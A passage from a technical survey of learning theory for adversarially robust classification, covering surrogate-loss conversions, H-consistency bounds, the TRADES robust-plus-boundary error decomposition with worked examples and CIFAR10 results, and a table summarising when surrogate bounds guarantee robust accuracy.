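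When the classifier has a bias term, the theorem as printed assumes either a convex loss or balanced classes, but it requires both. If the classes are unbalanced, the slope of the surrogate risk at zero bias is proportional to the average label, which is nonzero, so the minimiser has a nonzero bias. If the loss is non-convex, a classifier with a bias large enough to give every point the same label can have a lower surrogate risk than the best classifier with no bias.

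Dobriban and colleagues also prove finite-sample rates, but only for the robust 0-1 loss. For any data distribution, the training robust error is within order √(d/n) of the true robust error for all linear classifiers at once. The proof notes that expanding a half-space by ε in every direction gives another half-space, so the adversary does not increase the VC dimension. For one feature and classifiers whose regions consist of at most 2k intervals, the rate is k/√n.

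Minimising the robust 0-1 loss directly would therefore need the same number of examples, up to constants, as minimising a surrogate with an excess risk of √(d/n) and a linear conversion, so the surrogate's advantage is in computation.

The paper gives no such rates for surrogate losses. In its five-feature simulation, the difference between robust and clean error shrank as n grew under the hinge loss at every budget, but stayed large under the linear loss. For budgets below 0.5, both losses have the same best direction in this model, so the two curves should eventually meet, and any contrast between them comes from finite samples.

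### Bounds within a class of classifiers

For data that are not Gaussian, the best linear classifier may have a much higher surrogate risk than the best function of any kind. The H-consistency bounds of the previous section, which Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced in 2022, compare the learner with the best member of its class H instead. Their general form is

(excess robust error within H) + G₀ ≤ ζ( (excess surrogate risk within H) + G_φ ).

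where G₀ and G_φ are the minimizability gaps of the robust 0-1 loss and the surrogate.

This form suits sample-size calculations because learning theory usually bounds the excess risk within a class. But the gaps do not depend on n, so more samples do not shrink them. In the previous section's two-position example, the gap is 0.10 for both the robust 0-1 loss and the ramp loss. With a linear conversion and a constant of 1, the gaps cancel, and the excess robust error goes to zero as the excess surrogate risk does. With a square-root conversion, the same gaps would keep the bound from falling below √0.10 − 0.10, or about 22 percentage points.

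Frank cites a 2023 paper by Mao and colleagues for an adversarial bound on a modified ramp loss. Frank's paper also leaves open whether its own conversions could sharpen such bounds for restricted classes.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Another approach is to apply a surrogate to the clean error and treat the adversary's contribution separately. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write robust error as clean error plus boundary error, the same split that Tanner and colleagues use. For a non-negative, consistent surrogate with φ(0) ≥ 1 and any λ > 0, they prove

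robust error − lowest clean error ≤ Ψ⁻¹(excess clean surrogate risk) + E[ max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ],

where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget of x. Ψ⁻¹ is the ordinary conversion without an adversary, for example Ψ⁻¹(z) = z for the hinge loss. The last term bounds the boundary error, because φ is at least 1 whenever f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs.

The inequality holds for every distribution and every score function. Its first term goes to zero as the clean surrogate risk approaches its minimum, but the second term need not be small, and reducing one term can increase the other. The inequality also compares robust error with the lowest clean error, which may be far below any achievable robust error.

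In an example from the same paper, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label switches every ε. The classifier with the lowest clean error has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. A classifier that always predicts positive has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%, which is the lowest possible robust error. With the hinge loss and scores of ±1, the bound is 1 + 1/λ for the first classifier and 1 for the second if λ ≤ 1. Robust error can never exceed 1, so neither bound is informative.

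Zhang and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, meaning that its two sides are almost equal for some distribution, score function and λ. It may still be loose on a particular dataset. On one easy task, telling the digits 1 and 3 apart in MNIST, they found that the two sides differed by less than 0.007. Ordinary training made no clean errors there, so the lowest clean error was a reasonable benchmark.

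The bound led to a training method called TRADES, which minimises the clean surrogate loss plus the second term. The classifier it selects depends on λ. In the example with two positions, the hinge version of TRADES with λ = 1 labels both positions positive, which gives the lowest robust error, 35%. With λ = 20 it selects the classifier with the lowest clean error, whose robust error is 100%, and more data would not correct a bad choice of λ.

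TRADES avoids one weakness of adversarial training with a convex loss. In the previous section's ball example, the hinge loss fails because of scores close to 0. Under TRADES, those scores make the second term about φ(0), so a constant classifier with a larger score has a lower loss.

On CIFAR10, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy against an attack with 20 gradient steps. Ordinary adversarial training reached 87.3% and 47.0%. These experiments used ten classes and the cross-entropy loss, whereas the theorem covers two classes and concerns expected losses. Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples for future work. The second term in TRADES does not involve labels, so a learner can estimate it from unlabelled examples, which could reduce the need for labelled data.

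### When a surrogate sample bound is a bound on accuracy

To limit robust error, the sample bound has to apply to the surrogate loss on perturbed test points. A bound for clean points limits only clean error, unless a separate bound covers the boundary term. A bound on excess risk also depends on whether the comparison is with all score functions or a limited class. Any upper bound on robust error in the table below also bounds clean error, but clean error may not be close to its own minimum.

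| Condition | What a surrogate bound then guarantees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is never below the 0-1 loss, and the bound limits the risk itself, not the excess | Robust error no higher than the surrogate risk | Margin bounds |
| The lowest robust error is zero | Linear conversion with constant 1/φ(0) | Frank |
| The loss satisfies C(½) < φ(0), as the ramp loss does | Linear conversion for every distribution | Frank |
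| The loss is convex and consistent without an adversary, and an optimal attack leaves the labels uneven by at least α | Linear conversion, with a constant that grows as α shrinks | Frank |
| The loss is convex and consistent without an adversary, the data have a density, and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy | A slower conversion that depends on the distribution | Frank |
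| The loss is the hinge, and the learner can choose the best cut-off | Excess robust error at most half the excess hinge risk | Average over cut-offs |
| The classifier is linear without a bias term, the data follow the Gaussian mixture, and the constraint is on Euclidean length | The same best direction, with a linear conversion near the optimum | Dobriban and colleagues, plus the calculation above |
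| The class is restricted and has an H-consistency bound | Robust error close to the best in the class, up to the minimizability gaps | H-consistency |
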